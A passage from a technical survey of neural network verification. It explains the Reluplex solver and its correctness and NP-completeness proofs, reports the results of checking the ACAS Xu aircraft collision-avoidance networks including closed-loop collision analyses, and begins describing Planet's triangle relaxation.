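| Pivot e₁ with x, return e₁ to 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | e₂ = 0.5 |
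| Pivot e₂ with t, return e₂ to 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | nothing |

After the third row all the linear constraints hold, but the first hidden node has an output of 0.5 for an input of 0. One repair fixes this, and two more pivots update the network's input and the second hidden node to match. The second node's input is now −0.5, and ReLU(−0.5) = 0 already equals q. The solver reaches the answer x = 0.5 without having to decide whether either ReLU is active, and running the network on 0.5 confirms that y = 0.5.

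The run also depended on a lucky choice of pivot. In the third row, the solver could have pivoted e₃ with q instead of p, setting q to 0.5. The repair would then have raised t to 0.5. But t = −x and x cannot be negative, so Simplex would have had to return t to 0, breaking the pair again. The limit of five repairs is for such cases.

Katz and colleagues speculated that the same mechanism would work for other piecewise linear layers, such as max-pooling layers, which pass on the largest of several values. Researchers still build on the procedure, for instance in *Conv-Reluplex* (2026), a verification framework for convolutional networks.

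### Cutting down the number of cases

Two further techniques, bound tightening and conflict analysis, made Reluplex much faster. Bound tightening applies the interval-bound calculation to the equations in the tableau to derive narrower limits for the variables. Interval bounds are normally calculated only from the input towards the output, but pivots rewrite the equations, so Reluplex can also derive bounds in the opposite direction. After the first pivot in the example, the tableau contains p = y − q − e₃. Since q cannot be negative and e₃ must be 0, p cannot exceed y. If the query had required y to be at most 0.3, the solver would have derived the same limit for p, although the input range alone allows p to reach 1.

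Narrower limits can determine the state of a ReLU without a case split, as the input range from 0 to 1 does for both ReLUs in the example. Each case split also changes a limit, which the solver can then use to derive further limits.

Linear programming software usually tightens bounds sparingly, because each calculation takes time. In Reluplex, the benefit justified the extra time. The solver tightened the bounds of one variable after every pivot, and those of the whole tableau once every few thousand pivots. Katz and colleagues often observed that splitting on about 10% of the ReLUs settled all the others. Their test networks had 300 ReLUs, so this would mean splitting on about 30, which gives at most 2³⁰ combinations (about a billion) instead of 2³⁰⁰.

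Conflict analysis lets Reluplex skip some of the remaining combinations of active and inactive states. Bound tightening sometimes gives a variable a lower limit above its upper limit, which means the current combination is impossible. A simple solver would then try the other case of the most recent split. But suppose the solver finds a contradiction after eight nested splits, and the contradiction follows from the first five alone. All eight combinations of states for the last three splits would then lead to the same contradiction, so Reluplex can undo those three immediately and try the other case of the fifth. SMT solvers and solvers for purely logical formulas have long used this technique.

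Katz and colleagues also describe a shortcut for ReLUs whose bounds almost settle whether they are active or inactive. If the lower limit of s is very slightly negative, such as −0.001, the solver can raise it to 0 and treat the ReLU as active. This restricts the search, as the linear regions of Bastani and colleagues do, so if the solver finds no solution, it still has to check the part it left out.

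### What the correctness proof covers

Katz and colleagues proved that Reluplex, as a set of mathematical rules, is sound and complete. The proof handles the two possible answers separately.

If Reluplex returns "satisfiable", it has found a value for every variable. Pivots only rearrange the equations, and updates keep them true, so the final values satisfy the original equations. The solver only narrows the limits, so values within the final limits are also within the original ones. Reluplex returns this result only after checking every ReLU pair, so the values satisfy the ReLU constraints too.

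An "unsatisfiable" answer is correct because the solver can never rule out a solution that exists. Rearranging the equations leaves the solution intact. Any newly derived limit follows from the equations and the old limits, so the solution satisfies it too. At a case split, s is either at least 0 or at most 0 in the solution, so the solution satisfies at least one of the two subproblems. Simplex cannot report a contradiction in that subproblem. It does so only when a variable is outside its limits and no permitted change to the other variables can bring it back, but moving them towards their values in the solution would bring it back. So if every subproblem ends in a contradiction, no solution exists.

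Completeness requires only one strategy that always reaches an answer. One such strategy is to split on every ReLU at the start and then run simplex on each resulting linear program, choosing pivots by a rule that is known to terminate. This would be impractically slow on a large network. The strategy that Katz and colleagues used also terminates, because it allows only a fixed number of repairs to each pair before a split.

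The split rule printed in the 2017 paper is slightly too weak for this argument. It only changes a bound on s, which doesn't force p to have the right value. To make each subproblem an ordinary linear program, the active case also needs the equation p = s, and the inactive case needs p = 0. Adding these equations doesn't affect the rest of the proof.

A more serious difference between the rules and the program is that the proof assumes exact arithmetic, while the program uses floating-point numbers, which the computer rounds after each operation. SMT solvers normally use exact arithmetic and store every number as a fraction. But a large network can require millions of pivots, each with many multiplications and divisions, and the fractions can grow very long. According to Katz and colleagues, exact arithmetic is usually at least ten times slower, so they chose floating point.

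Reluplex checked for accumulated rounding errors after every 5,000 pivots. It put the current values of the non-basic variables into the original equations, recalculated the basic variables and compared the results with the stored values. If the total difference exceeded 10⁻⁶, it rebuilt the tableau from the original equations with a short series of pivots. Most of the experiments required at most two rebuilds.

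Katz and colleagues stated that these checks increase confidence in the results but do not guarantee soundness. Running the network is enough to check a "satisfiable" answer, but a rounding error could make the solver wrongly answer "unsatisfiable" by discarding a subproblem that contains a counterexample. Nothing in the output would reveal the mistake, so the program's "unsatisfiable" results are very strong evidence rather than proofs. Katz and colleagues suggested repeating the final steps in exact arithmetic or having the solver produce a proof that a separate program could check, but they left both for future work. Rounding errors later caused verifiers to give wrong answers.

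### Why the problem is NP-complete

Katz and colleagues also proved that the problem is NP-complete. A yes-or-no problem is in NP if a computer, given a short certificate, can confirm a "yes" in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. An NP-complete problem is in NP and is at least as hard as every other problem in NP, so a polynomial-time method for solving one would give polynomial-time methods for all of NP. Nobody has found such a method, and most computer scientists believe that none exists.

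Here the problem is whether a given ReLU network has an input that meets some linear constraints and leads to an output that meets others. To show that this is hard, Katz and colleagues translated a famous NP-complete problem, 3-SAT, into questions about networks. A 3-SAT formula consists of clauses joined by "and". Each clause joins three literals by "or", and a literal is either a variable or its negation. For example:

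(A or B or not C) and (not A or C or D).

The question is whether some choice of true and false for the variables makes the whole formula true. The network has one input for each variable, with 1 for true and 0 for false. It computes the negation of x as 1 − x, and it evaluates each clause with a single ReLU:

clause = 1 − max(0, 1 − (sum of the three literals)).

If all three literals are 0, the result is 1 − 1 = 0. If one or more are 1, the sum is at least 1, so the maximum is 0 and the result is 1. The ReLU keeps the result at 1 when two or three literals are true. The network then adds the results for all the clauses, and the output constraint requires this total to equal the number of clauses.

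In the example, let A be true and the other variables false. The literals in the first clause are then 1, 0 and 1, so that clause gives 1. The literals in the second are all 0, so it gives 0. The total is 1 instead of the required 2, so this choice fails. If C is also true, both clauses give 1 and the total is 2. As long as every input is 0 or 1, finding an input that gives the required total is therefore the same as solving the formula.

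A linear constraint can require an input to lie between 0 and 1, but it cannot exclude the values in between, and the translation fails if inputs can take those values. If every input is 0.5, every literal is also 0.5, negated or not. The sum for each clause is then 1.5, each clause gives 1, and the network accepts every formula, including those that cannot be satisfied.

The proof therefore needs a step that forces each input close to 0 or 1. Katz and colleagues added two more ReLUs for each input x, which compute

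max(0, ε − x) + max(0, x − 1 + ε)

for a very small ε, and they required the result to lie between 0 and ε. They wrote that this holds only when x is within ε of 0 or 1. In fact it holds for every x between 0 and 1. At x = 0.5 both terms are 0, which is within the permitted range, so the construction as printed still accepts every formula.

Sälzer and Lange (2021), in *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks*, pointed out the mistake and corrected it. Their replacement computes

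max(0, ½ − x) + max(0, x − ½) − ½,

which equals |x − ½| − ½, and requires the result to be 0. This leaves only x = 0 and x = 1, so the inputs are exactly true or false and no ε is necessary. (The first two terms are the example network of this section, shifted by ½.) Katz and colleagues had meanwhile repaired the step in an extended version of their paper, by requiring the result of their own formula to be at least ε/2.

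Sälzer and Lange found another gap in the proof that the problem is in NP. Katz and colleagues used the input itself as the certificate, since anyone can run the network on it and check the output. But the input consists of real numbers, and they did not explain why a suitable input should have a short description. If it needed an enormous number of digits, nobody could check it quickly.

Sälzer and Lange instead used a certificate that lists whether each ReLU is active or inactive. The list takes one bit per ReLU, and once the states are fixed, the remaining problem is a linear program, which a computer can solve in polynomial time. A year later, their *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks* (2022) showed that the original certificate also works. If a linear program with rational coefficients has an optimal solution, it has one that takes up only polynomial space, so whenever a suitable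 input exists, there is one with a short description. They also extended the result to networks with any piecewise linear activation function. The 2017 theorem is therefore true, although both halves of its original proof were incomplete.

### What the theorem means in practice

NP-completeness describes the worst case. Unless every problem in NP has a fast solution, no complete verifier can be fast on all networks and specifications. The networks in the proof encode logic problems and don't resemble networks anyone would train, so the theorem doesn't show that a trained image classifier or aircraft controller is equally hard to verify. Katz and colleagues compare verifiers to solvers for logical formulas, which also deal with NP-complete problems and often perform reasonably well in practice.

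The theorem also only applies to complete verifiers, so incomplete methods such as interval bounds avoid the difficulty.

One might hope that the difficulty only arises for complicated networks. Sälzer and Lange showed that it doesn't take much. The problem remains NP-hard (at least as hard as everything in NP) for networks with one hidden layer and one output, even if the specification only limits each input and output separately. For a formula with n variables, their network computes

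y = Σ |xᵢ − ½| − Σ max(0, 1 − (sum of the literals in a clause)),

with the first sum over the variables and the second over the clauses. The constraint on the output is y = n/2. The first sum can reach n/2 only if every input is 0 or 1, and the second can only reduce y, by 1 for each clause that is false. So y equals n/2 exactly when the inputs solve the formula. The formula above, with four variables and two clauses, needs only ten ReLUs, and its target is y = 2.

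Limiting the weights doesn't make the problem much easier either. Sälzer and Lange proved that it is still NP-hard if all weights and biases are limited to 0, one positive number and one negative number. They concluded that researchers are unlikely to find a practically relevant class of networks for which the problem is always easy.

Their other main result is that a computer can solve the problem in polynomial time, however many inputs the network has, if the number of ReLUs stays below some fixed limit, because it can go through all the combinations of active and inactive states. The problem is therefore hard because of the number of ReLUs. In practice, only the ReLUs whose state remains open after bound tightening matter, so a query about a small neighbourhood of one input can be manageable even in a network with thousands of ReLUs.

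The theorem also has a consequence for proofs of safety. Every "yes" answer, meaning that a counterexample exists, has a short certificate. When a specification is true, the answer is "no", and the definition of NP does not guarantee a short certificate for that. Most computer scientists believe that for NP-complete problems, some "no" answers have no short proof in any proof system. If they are right, some true specifications of ReLU networks have only extremely long proofs, and better solvers would not change that. Only experiments can show whether networks that people want to use are among these cases.

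### A comparison with general-purpose solvers

Katz and colleagues compared Reluplex with five established solvers on two networks, each with 300 ReLUs, from a prototype collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Four of the solvers, CVC4, Z3, Yices and MathSat, are SMT solvers, and DLV also used Z3. The fifth, Gurobi, is commercial software for solving linear programs, including those in which some variables must be whole numbers. Each solver had four hours for each of eight simple queries, which asked whether a particular network output could reach a given value.

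| Solver | Queries solved | Time for each solved query, in seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Reluplex | 8 | 2 to 93 |
| Gurobi | 3 | 1 |
| Yices | 2 | 1 and 37 |
| MathSat | 2 | 2,040 and 9,780 |
| CVC4 | 0 | none |
| Z3 | 0 | none |

Reluplex solved seven of the eight queries in under ten seconds. Katz and colleagues attribute the SMT solvers' poor results to exact arithmetic and a lack of direct support for ReLUs. Exact arithmetic does not explain Gurobi's results. Gurobi was faster than Reluplex on the three queries it solved, and according to its logs, it finished quickly when it could avoid case splits and ran out of time when it could not. Reluplex used a modified version of GLPK, a free linear programming package, for its simplex steps, so its advantage over Gurobi probably came from how it handled ReLUs, not from faster linear programming.

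The comparison is limited, however, because all eight queries were satisfiable, so each solver only had to find one suitable input. To prove a specification, a solver has to show that no input violates it, and a method that is good at finding inputs may be poor at this. Repairing one ReLU at a time can lead Reluplex to a solution, but when none exists, the solver depends on its case splits and derived bounds. A program that only searches for inputs, as the attacks on image classifiers do, might also have solved these eight queries. Katz and colleagues also proved several properties of the aircraft networks with Reluplex, but they report no attempt to do the same with the other solvers.

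The other weakness is the form in which Gurobi received the problem. Katz and colleagues gave it two switches for each ReLU, "on" and "off", which must be 0 or 1 and add up to 1. Using a very large constant M, they wrote p = ReLU(s) as

p ≥ 0, s − M·off ≤ p ≤ s + M·off, p ≤ M·on, s ≤ M·on.

If the ReLU is on, the middle constraint becomes p = s, and the last two have no effect because M is large. If it is off, the last two constraints give p ≤ 0 and s ≤ 0, so p = 0, and the middle one has no effect.

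This is correct, but the size of M affects the solver's speed. A solver of this type first lets the switches take fractional values, which gives an ordinary linear program, and uses the result to decide which cases it can skip. Suppose s = 0, so the true value of p is 0. With both switches at ½, the constraints allow p to be as large as M/2. If M is a million, p can be 500,000, and the linear program gives the solver almost no information about the network. If s always lies between −1 and 1, then M = 1 is large enough, and p can be at most 0.5.

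Sälzer and Lange describe a version of this encoding with separate constants for each node, which only have to be as large as the values the node can receive. Finding such constants requires limits on the network's inputs. The aircraft networks' inputs are distances, angles and speeds, which all have natural limits, so interval bounds would have been enough to calculate much smaller constants. Gurobi's three solved queries are therefore weak evidence of what mixed-integer solvers could do with a better encoding, and within a year other groups had obtained much stronger results with these solvers.

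## 2017: proving properties of aircraft collision-avoidance networks

The two aircraft networks in the solver comparison belong to a set of 45 that a Stanford group trained for ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Katz and colleagues used Reluplex to check ten properties of the set, and the networks later became one of the most popular test problems for verifiers. Proofs about them had a practical use because safety-critical avionics need certification, and neural networks had not been used there before.

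### From a lookup table to 45 networks

After a series of mid-air collisions in the 1970s, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) developed an onboard system called TCAS, which all large commercial aircraft must now carry. ACAS X is the family of systems meant to succeed it, and ACAS Xu is the version for unmanned aircraft. Once a second, it compares the aircraft that carries it (the ownship) with a nearby aircraft (the intruder) and chooses one of five advisories. "Clear of conflict" means that no turn is necessary. The other four are weak turns to the left or right, at 1.5 degrees per second, and strong turns, at 3 degrees per second. The choice depends on seven quantities:

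| Symbol | Meaning | Values |
|---|---|---|
| ρ | distance between the aircraft | 0 to 60,760 feet |
| θ | direction of the intruder, measured from the ownship's heading | −π to π radians |
| ψ | heading of the intruder, measured from the ownship's heading | −π to π radians |
| v_own | speed of the ownship | 100 to 1,200 feet per second |
| v_int | speed of the intruder | 0 to 1,200 feet per second |
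| τ | time until the aircraft lose their vertical separation | 0 to 100 seconds |
| a_prev | previous advisory | one of the five |

The designers worked out the best advisories in advance. They modelled an encounter as a Markov decision process, in which each action leads to various next states with known probabilities, and used dynamic programming to score every advisory in every state. The resulting table took hundreds of gigabytes. Removing states where the scores varied smoothly made it 180 times smaller, but it still held 600 million numbers (five scores for each of 120 million states) and needed over 2 GB. Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen (2018), in *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, explain that this was too much for certified avionics. Certifying new aircraft hardware is slow and expensive, so they wanted a version under 120 MB, which would be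 small enough to run on older hardware.

In 2016, Julian, Lopez and colleagues proposed, in *Policy Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, replacing the table with a single deep network that takes all seven quantities as inputs and outputs the five scores. The network had about 600,000 parameters and needed roughly a thousandth of the table's memory. In many states the best two scores are almost equal, so even a small error can change the advisory. The group therefore trained the network with larger penalties for errors that made the best advisory look worse or the others look better. This raised its agreement with the table on turning advisories from 72–74% to 90–94%.

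The single network took 50 times as long to run as a table lookup, which was a problem for a system that may have to handle 30 intruders within a second. Julian and colleagues solved this by training a separate small network for each combination of the five possible previous advisories and nine values of τ (0, 1, 5, 10, 20, 40, 60, 80 and 100 seconds). Each of the 45 networks takes the other five quantities as inputs and outputs five scores, and the system runs only the one that fits the current situation. In the version that Katz and colleagues checked, each network has 300 ReLUs in six hidden layers, and the whole set needs less than 3 MB. The split was meant to increase speed, but it also made the networks small enough for Reluplex to handle.

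The networks did about as well as the table across 10 million simulated encounters. Near mid-air collisions occurred in 1.47 of every 10,000 encounters with the table, compared with 1.85 with the first set of 45 networks and 1.45 after two changes to the training. These averages show little about rare failures. Julian and Kochenderfer (2019), in *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, point out that simulations, like other tests, cannot guarantee correct behaviour.

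### The ten properties

Katz and colleagues wrote properties of three kinds: the system should not give unnecessary turning advisories, it should not give inconsistent advisories within a region, and it should not order strong turns when τ is high. In their version of the networks a score is a cost, so the advisory with the lowest score wins. Three of the properties, with distances in feet, angles in radians and speeds in feet per second, are:

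- Property 1: if ρ ≥ 55,947.691, v_own ≥ 1,145 and v_int ≤ 60, the score for clear of conflict is at most 1,500. The intruder is more than ten miles away and much slower than the ownship. This applies to all 45 networks.
- Property 3: if 1,500 ≤ ρ ≤ 1,800, −0.06 ≤ θ ≤ 0.06, ψ ≥ 3.10, v_own ≥ 980 and v_int ≥ 960, clear of conflict does not have the lowest score. The intruder is straight ahead and flying towards the ownship. This applies to 42 networks, leaving out those for a previous advisory of clear of conflict and a τ of 60 seconds or more.
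- Property 8: if ρ ≤ 60,760, −π ≤ θ ≤ −0.75π, −0.1 ≤ ψ ≤ 0.1, and both speeds are between 600 and 1,200, the lowest score belongs to weak left or clear of conflict. The intruder is behind the ownship, to the right, and flying in almost the same direction. This applies to one network, for a previous advisory of weak left and a τ of 100 seconds.

The times below are Reluplex's totals over the networks for which the search finished.

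| | Requirement | Networks | Result | Time in seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | limited score for clear of conflict if the intruder is distant and slow | 45 | proved on 41, timed out on 4 | 394,517 |
| 2 | clear of conflict never has the worst score in the same situation | 36 | proved on 1, counterexamples on 35 | 463 and 82,419 |
| 3 | no clear of conflict if the intruder is straight ahead and approaching | 42 | proved on all | 28,156 |
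| 4 | no clear of conflict if the intruder is straight ahead, flying the same way but slower | 42 | proved on all | 12,475 |
| 5 | strong right if the intruder is near and approaching from the left | 1 | proved | 19,355 |
| 6 | clear of conflict if the intruder is far enough away | 1 | proved | 180,288 |
| 7 | no strong turn if vertical separation is large | 1 | timed out | not applicable |
| 8 | weak left or clear of conflict after weak left, if vertical separation is large | 1 | counterexample | 40,102 |
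| 9 | strong left for a nearby intruder, even after weak right | 1 | proved | 99,634 |
| 10 | clear of conflict for a distant intruder | 1 | proved | 19,944 |

The tests covered 171 cases, each pairing one network with one property. Reluplex proved the property in 130 cases, found counterexamples in 36 and timed out on 5. The finished cases took about ten days of computing in total. Like all of Reluplex's "unsatisfiable" answers, the proofs depend on rounding errors not having caused a wrong result.

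How long a proof took depended heavily on how much of the input space the property covered. Property 4, which restricts every input to a fairly narrow range, took an average of five minutes per network. Property 1, which allows any direction and heading, took more than two and a half hours per network. Property 7 timed out. It covers every distance, angle and speed for which the network was built, so bound tightening could do very little at the start. Katz and colleagues attribute the timeout to this large domain and to the particular network. Of the properties tested, property 7 most resembles what a regulator might ask for, because it is a simple rule that covers all inputs.

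Six of the ten properties apply to only one network each. A proof that one network outputs "clear of conflict" when the intruder is distant does not extend to the other 44, because each network has its own weights.

### What a failed property means

Katz and colleagues found counterexamples to two properties. They judged the failure of property 2 acceptable. The networks are strongly biased towards repeating the previous advisory, so after a turning advisory they may rate "clear of conflict" as the worst advisory even when the intruder is far away. Property 8 failed because the network disagreed with the lookup table. Simulations had already revealed this discrepancy, and Katz and colleagues planned to retrain the network.

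The decision on property 2 is easy to defend. An unnecessary turn ten miles from a slow aircraft is a nuisance rather than a danger, and counterexamples often show people that they specified the wrong thing. But a specification is a weak test if it can be dropped after it fails. The researchers could have replaced property 2 with a version that allowed for the bias, for instance that clear of conflict may be worst only if the previous advisory is best, and checked that. The paper reports no such check, so for 35 networks it explains the counterexamples but provides no new guarantee.

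The table provided an independent standard for property 8. In *Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams*, Boniol, Brunel and colleagues (2026) have since checked the ten properties on the ACAS Xu tables themselves. Property 8 holds there, which supports the view that the network was at fault. Properties 1 and 2 fail on three of the five tables (there is one for each previous advisory). If that result is correct, property 2 required behavior that the reference system itself does not show, and Katz and colleagues were right to give it up.

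The claim that several properties proved for the networks are false for the tables depends on properties 1 and 2, for which the evidence is unclear. Both properties are about scores, but Boniol and colleagues store only the winning advisory for each state and do not explain how they translated the properties. They also list properties 5 and 7 as failing on some tables, but Katz and colleagues stated these only for cases where the previous advisory was clear of conflict, and both hold on that table.

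Boniol and colleagues raise the question of whether the tables or the written properties define correct behaviour, and a verifier cannot answer it. Aviation engineers could at least compare the two. Most tasks given to neural networks have no such table, so the written property would have to be the only standard.

### Robustness tests

Katz and colleagues also tested local robustness on one of the networks. They chose five arbitrary inputs and checked five radii around each: 0.1, 0.075, 0.05, 0.025 and 0.01. Three of the inputs were robust at every radius. The other two were robust at 0.025 but not at 0.05. If the radii refer to the scale used in training, on which every input has a range of one, a radius of 0.1 covers changes of about 6,000 feet in distance and 36 degrees in each angle, in either direction and all at once.

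The time needed grew quickly with the radius, as more ReLUs remained undecided. For the fifth input, the proof took 6 seconds at 0.01, 221 seconds at 0.025 and 14,560 seconds (about four hours) at 0.1.

In September 2017, the same group discussed the drawbacks of local robustness in *Towards Proving the Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017). Local robustness covers only one input at a time, and someone has to choose an acceptable radius for each. Near a boundary between two advisories, even a tiny radius may be too large, because the advisory has to change somewhere. They had therefore proposed global robustness, which requires every output to differ by less than ε between any two inputs in a region that are at most δ apart.

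To check global robustness, the solver needs two copies of the network, one for each input, which doubles the number of ReLUs. Because neither input is fixed, bound tightening also fixes fewer ReLUs as active or inactive. Reluplex could prove local robustness for networks with several hundred nodes, but it could prove global robustness only for networks with a few dozen, so the ACAS Xu networks were too large for the global check.

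As a compromise, Katz and colleagues suggested fixing one of the inputs, x₀, and requiring that the outputs change by at most ε when the input moves by at most δ from x₀. In the example network y = |x|, x₀ = 0.5 is on the boundary between "small" and "large", so the network is not locally robust there at any radius. But it can still pass the new test. With δ = 0.018, the output changes by at most 0.018, so the network passes for ε = 0.02 and fails for ε = 0.01.

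They ran this test on five inputs of one ACAS Xu network, with δ = 0.018 and ε set to 0.01, 0.02 and 0.03. The network passed in 12 of the 15 cases. Most cases took between 7 and 25 minutes on a single machine, but one proof took more than ten hours (38,161 seconds). Splitting that proof across five machines cut the time to about two and a half hours. The group expected parallel computing to be important for larger networks, and left open how to choose the inputs, δ and ε.

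### From correct advisories to safe flight

None of these results shows that an aircraft following the advisories will avoid a collision. In Property 3, for example, the two aircraft are at most 1,800 feet apart and approach each other at 1,940 feet per second or more, so they meet in less than a second. A near mid-air collision is usually defined as a horizontal distance below 500 feet without vertical separation. Even if the ownship began a strong turn at once, it would move only about 12 feet sideways before the intruder came within 500 feet. Proving the property shows that the networks do not output "clear of conflict" in this situation, but if the aircraft are at the same height, the advisory comes far too late.

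In 2015, Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues, in *A Formally Verified Hybrid System for the Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System*, studied the lookup table in the version of ACAS X for large aircraft, which issues advisories to climb or descend rather than turn. The core table divides the possible encounters into more than 29 million regions, too many to verify together with the motion of the aircraft. The researchers therefore used the laws of motion to work out when each advisory is safe, checked the proof with the theorem prover KeYmaera, and compared the table with these safe conditions.

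For an advisory to climb at 1,500 feet per minute or more, the model assumes that the aircraft accelerates upwards at a quarter of gravity or more until it reaches that rate. From level flight, the aircraft takes about 3 seconds to do this and rises 39 feet, after which it gains 25 feet per second. It has to get 100 feet above an intruder that started at the same height, which takes about 5.6 seconds in total. If the aircraft approach each other head-on at 800 feet per second, the advice is thus safe as long as they start more than about 4,940 feet apart. The full model also allows for a pilot who takes up to five seconds to respond, which adds at least 4,000 feet.

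Jeannin and colleagues proved such conditions for any speed, height and advisory of this kind, provided that the intruder holds its course and vertical speed and that the pilot complies. They then found cases in which the table's advisory conflicted with the safety theorem. Unlike the ten properties, the theorem is about collisions. Katz and colleagues recognised this difference and wrote that it would be interesting to combine the two approaches to verify that following a network's advisories avoids collisions.

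For the ACAS Xu networks, that means verifying the closed loop of networks and aircraft. In *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, Bak and Tran (2022) set out to prove this loop safe under favourable assumptions: perfect sensors, an ownship that follows every advisory exactly and at once, constant speeds for both aircraft, and an intruder that flies straight. A real system would have to handle much more, but it should at least be safe under these conditions.

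Bak and Tran worked backwards from the collisions:

1. They divided all possible collision states into 1,267,200 cells according to position, speeds, heading, previous advisory and whether the vertical separation was changing.
2. For each cell, they calculated exactly where the aircraft could have been one second earlier. This is possible because the equations of motion are linear while the turn rate stays the same.
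3. They rounded those earlier states to a grid, ran the networks on each grid point, and kept only the states in which the networks would have issued the advisory that leads to the collision.
4. They repeated this second by second. If no states remained, the cell was safe. If the aircraft were more than 60,760 feet apart, outside the system's range, they had found a complete path from a normal starting point to a collision.

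The method only has to run the networks, so it needs no solver and works for any type of network. Like any search over a grid, it is practical only with a small number of inputs. A proof also applies only to a system that rounds its inputs in the same way. This doesn't matter for collisions the method finds, since anyone can check them by replaying the encounter with the original networks and unrounded inputs.

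Bak and Tran usually found the first collision in less than a minute, and it also occurred with the original networks. In one encounter, the networks command a turn as soon as the intruder comes into range, but the ownship is too slow to get out of the way. In another, the intruder approaches from behind and the ownship is already moving away from its path, until the networks turn it back. Bak and Tran found this case particularly concerning because the collision would not have happened without the system. A third encounter lasts 159 seconds, with the intruder flying at only 390 feet per second. Shortly before the collision, the advisory switches from weak left to strong right, just as the angle θ jumps from −π to π. Both values describe the same direction, directly behind the ownship, but they are at opposite ends of the networks' input range.

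Bak and Tran proved that the system with rounded inputs is safe for part of the operating range, when the ownship flies at 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second. The proof took 32 minutes and covered 3.7 million cases. For speeds between 950 and 1,000 feet per second, they again found a collision using the original networks.

Random simulation would have revealed only some of this. Bak and Tran simulated encounters between aircraft at the same height in batches of 1.5 million and found an average of 17 collisions per batch, nearly all between a very slow ownship and a very fast intruder. Over 150 million runs, the fastest ownship in a collision flew at 452 feet per second, whereas the backward search found a case at 882. When the vertical separation was changing, simulation found only about one collision in every 14 batches.

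These results show that networks can satisfy properties 3 and 4 in all the cases Katz and colleagues checked and still steer an aircraft into a collision. The numbers are not estimates of the risk in real traffic, because the simulations drew every speed and angle with equal probability. They also do not show that the networks are worse than the table, since Bak and Tran analysed only the networks and some of the collisions may come from the policy the networks imitate.

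Other closed-loop analyses have proved safety under narrower conditions. According to Bak and Tran, an earlier study took 227 hours of processor time to guarantee safety for Horizontal CAS, a similar but simpler system, with both aircraft at fixed speeds. At the same two speeds, Bak and Tran's method proved the larger ACAS Xu networks safe with rounded inputs in about a minute. Other groups have verified the ACAS Xu networks in closed loop for specific encounters with small ranges of starting positions.

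### Sponsors and certification

Intel partly funded Reluplex, and Katz and colleagues thank Neal Suchy of the FAA, along with researchers at Intel and Google, for comments and support. The FAA, which regulates US aviation, was also developing ACAS X, and its TCAS programme office sponsored the proofs by Jeannin and colleagues as part of that work.

The networks seem to have remained a research prototype. In an April 2026 preprint, Boniol and colleagues described the lookup tables as certified and as the logic used in operation, and the networks as a proposed way to compress them. They mention no network that a regulator has certified or an operator has put into service, though a research preprint would not necessarily mention one if it existed.

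Boniol and colleagues also found reason for caution when they compared five of the networks with the tables, state by state. The networks matched on 92% to 99% of the states where the table's advisory is "clear of conflict", but on only 57% to 70% of those where the table's advisory is a turn. The range for turns is far below the 90% to 94% reported for the original single network. Part of the difference may come from the tables, which have almost four times as many states as the one Julian and colleagues describe and so may be a different version. Other engineers have suggested keeping the table for the regions where a network is unreliable, but this raises the memory needed from about 0.5 MB to at least 65 MB for each previous advisory.

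Boniol and colleagues propose replacing the networks with binary decision diagrams, one for each table. Each diagram tests the input bit by bit and merges all branches that lead to the same results. The five diagrams reproduce every advisory in the tables exactly and together need about 12 MB, well within the 120 MB available on older hardware. Checking a property on them takes only routine logic, without ReLUs or case splits. The diagrams do not keep the scores, which ACAS Xu needs when there are several intruders. For encounters with a single intruder, however, the memory shortage that led to the networks may no longer justify them.

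## Mid to late 2017: linear relaxations and mixed-integer encodings

Reluplex delayed case splits as long as possible. The verifiers that followed in 2017 were designed to need fewer splits, mainly by using tighter linear constraints for each undecided ReLU. Rüdiger Ehlers of the University of Bremen released the first of these tools, Planet, in May 2017 and described it in *Formal Verification of Piece-Wise Linear Feed-Forward Neural Networks*.

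### The triangle relaxation

Suppose the input s of a ReLU lies between a and b, with a below 0 and b above 0, so that its state is undecided. Plotted against s, the output p = max(0, s) is a bent line from (a, 0) through (0, 0) to (b, b). Linear constraints cannot describe a bent line exactly, but three of them describe the triangle with these points as its corners:

p ≥ 0, p ≥ s, p ≤ b(s − a)/(b − a).

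The last constraint is the straight line from (a, 0) to (b, b). The triangle is the smallest convex region that contains the bent line, so no other linear constraints on s and p alone can be tighter.

In the example network, with x between −1 and 1, both hidden nodes have a = −1 and b = 1. The constraints give p ≤ (x + 1)/2 for the first node and q ≤ (1 − x)/2 for the second. Adding these gives y ≤ 1, which is the true maximum. Interval bounds gave y ≤ 2, but the triangle constraints bound each node in terms of x, so when the limit on p rises, the limit on q falls. A single linear program can therefore prove y ≤ 1.2 without the four cases that the exact method needed.

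The relaxation still allows outputs that the network never produces. At x = 0, p and q can both be 0.5, which gives y = 1, although the real output is 0. The network satisfies the specification "y ≤ 0.5 for all x between −0.2 and 0.2", but triangles drawn for the range from −1 to 1 cannot prove it because they allow y = 1 at every x. Redrawing them with a = −0.2 and b = 0.2 lowers the upper bound on y to 0.2, which proves the specification.

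Planet first computes interval bounds for every node and uses them to construct the triangles. It then solves two linear programs per node to find the smallest and largest values the node can take under all the constraints, including the requirement that the output violates the specification. The new bounds give smaller triangles, and Planet repeats the process until the bounds hardly change. Ehlers gives similar constraints for max-pooling nodes, which Reluplex did not support directly.

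### Planet's search

When the relaxation alone does not prove the specification, Planet must split the problem into cases. It chooses the cases with a SAT solver, a program that decides whether a formula of true-or-false variables can be satisfied. Each ReLU has one variable for "active" and one for "inactive", and the formula requires exactly one of them to be true. Each max-pooling node has one variable for each input that might be the largest.

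As in an ordinary SMT solver, a SAT solver proposes states for the nodes, and an arithmetic component, here a linear programming solver, checks them. Planet runs this check before each new choice, using the relaxation for nodes whose states are still open. If the linear program has no solution, no counterexample has the combination of states fixed so far, and Planet gives the SAT solver a rule that excludes it. Once the SAT solver has fixed every node's state, the linear program describes the network exactly, and any solution is a counterexample.

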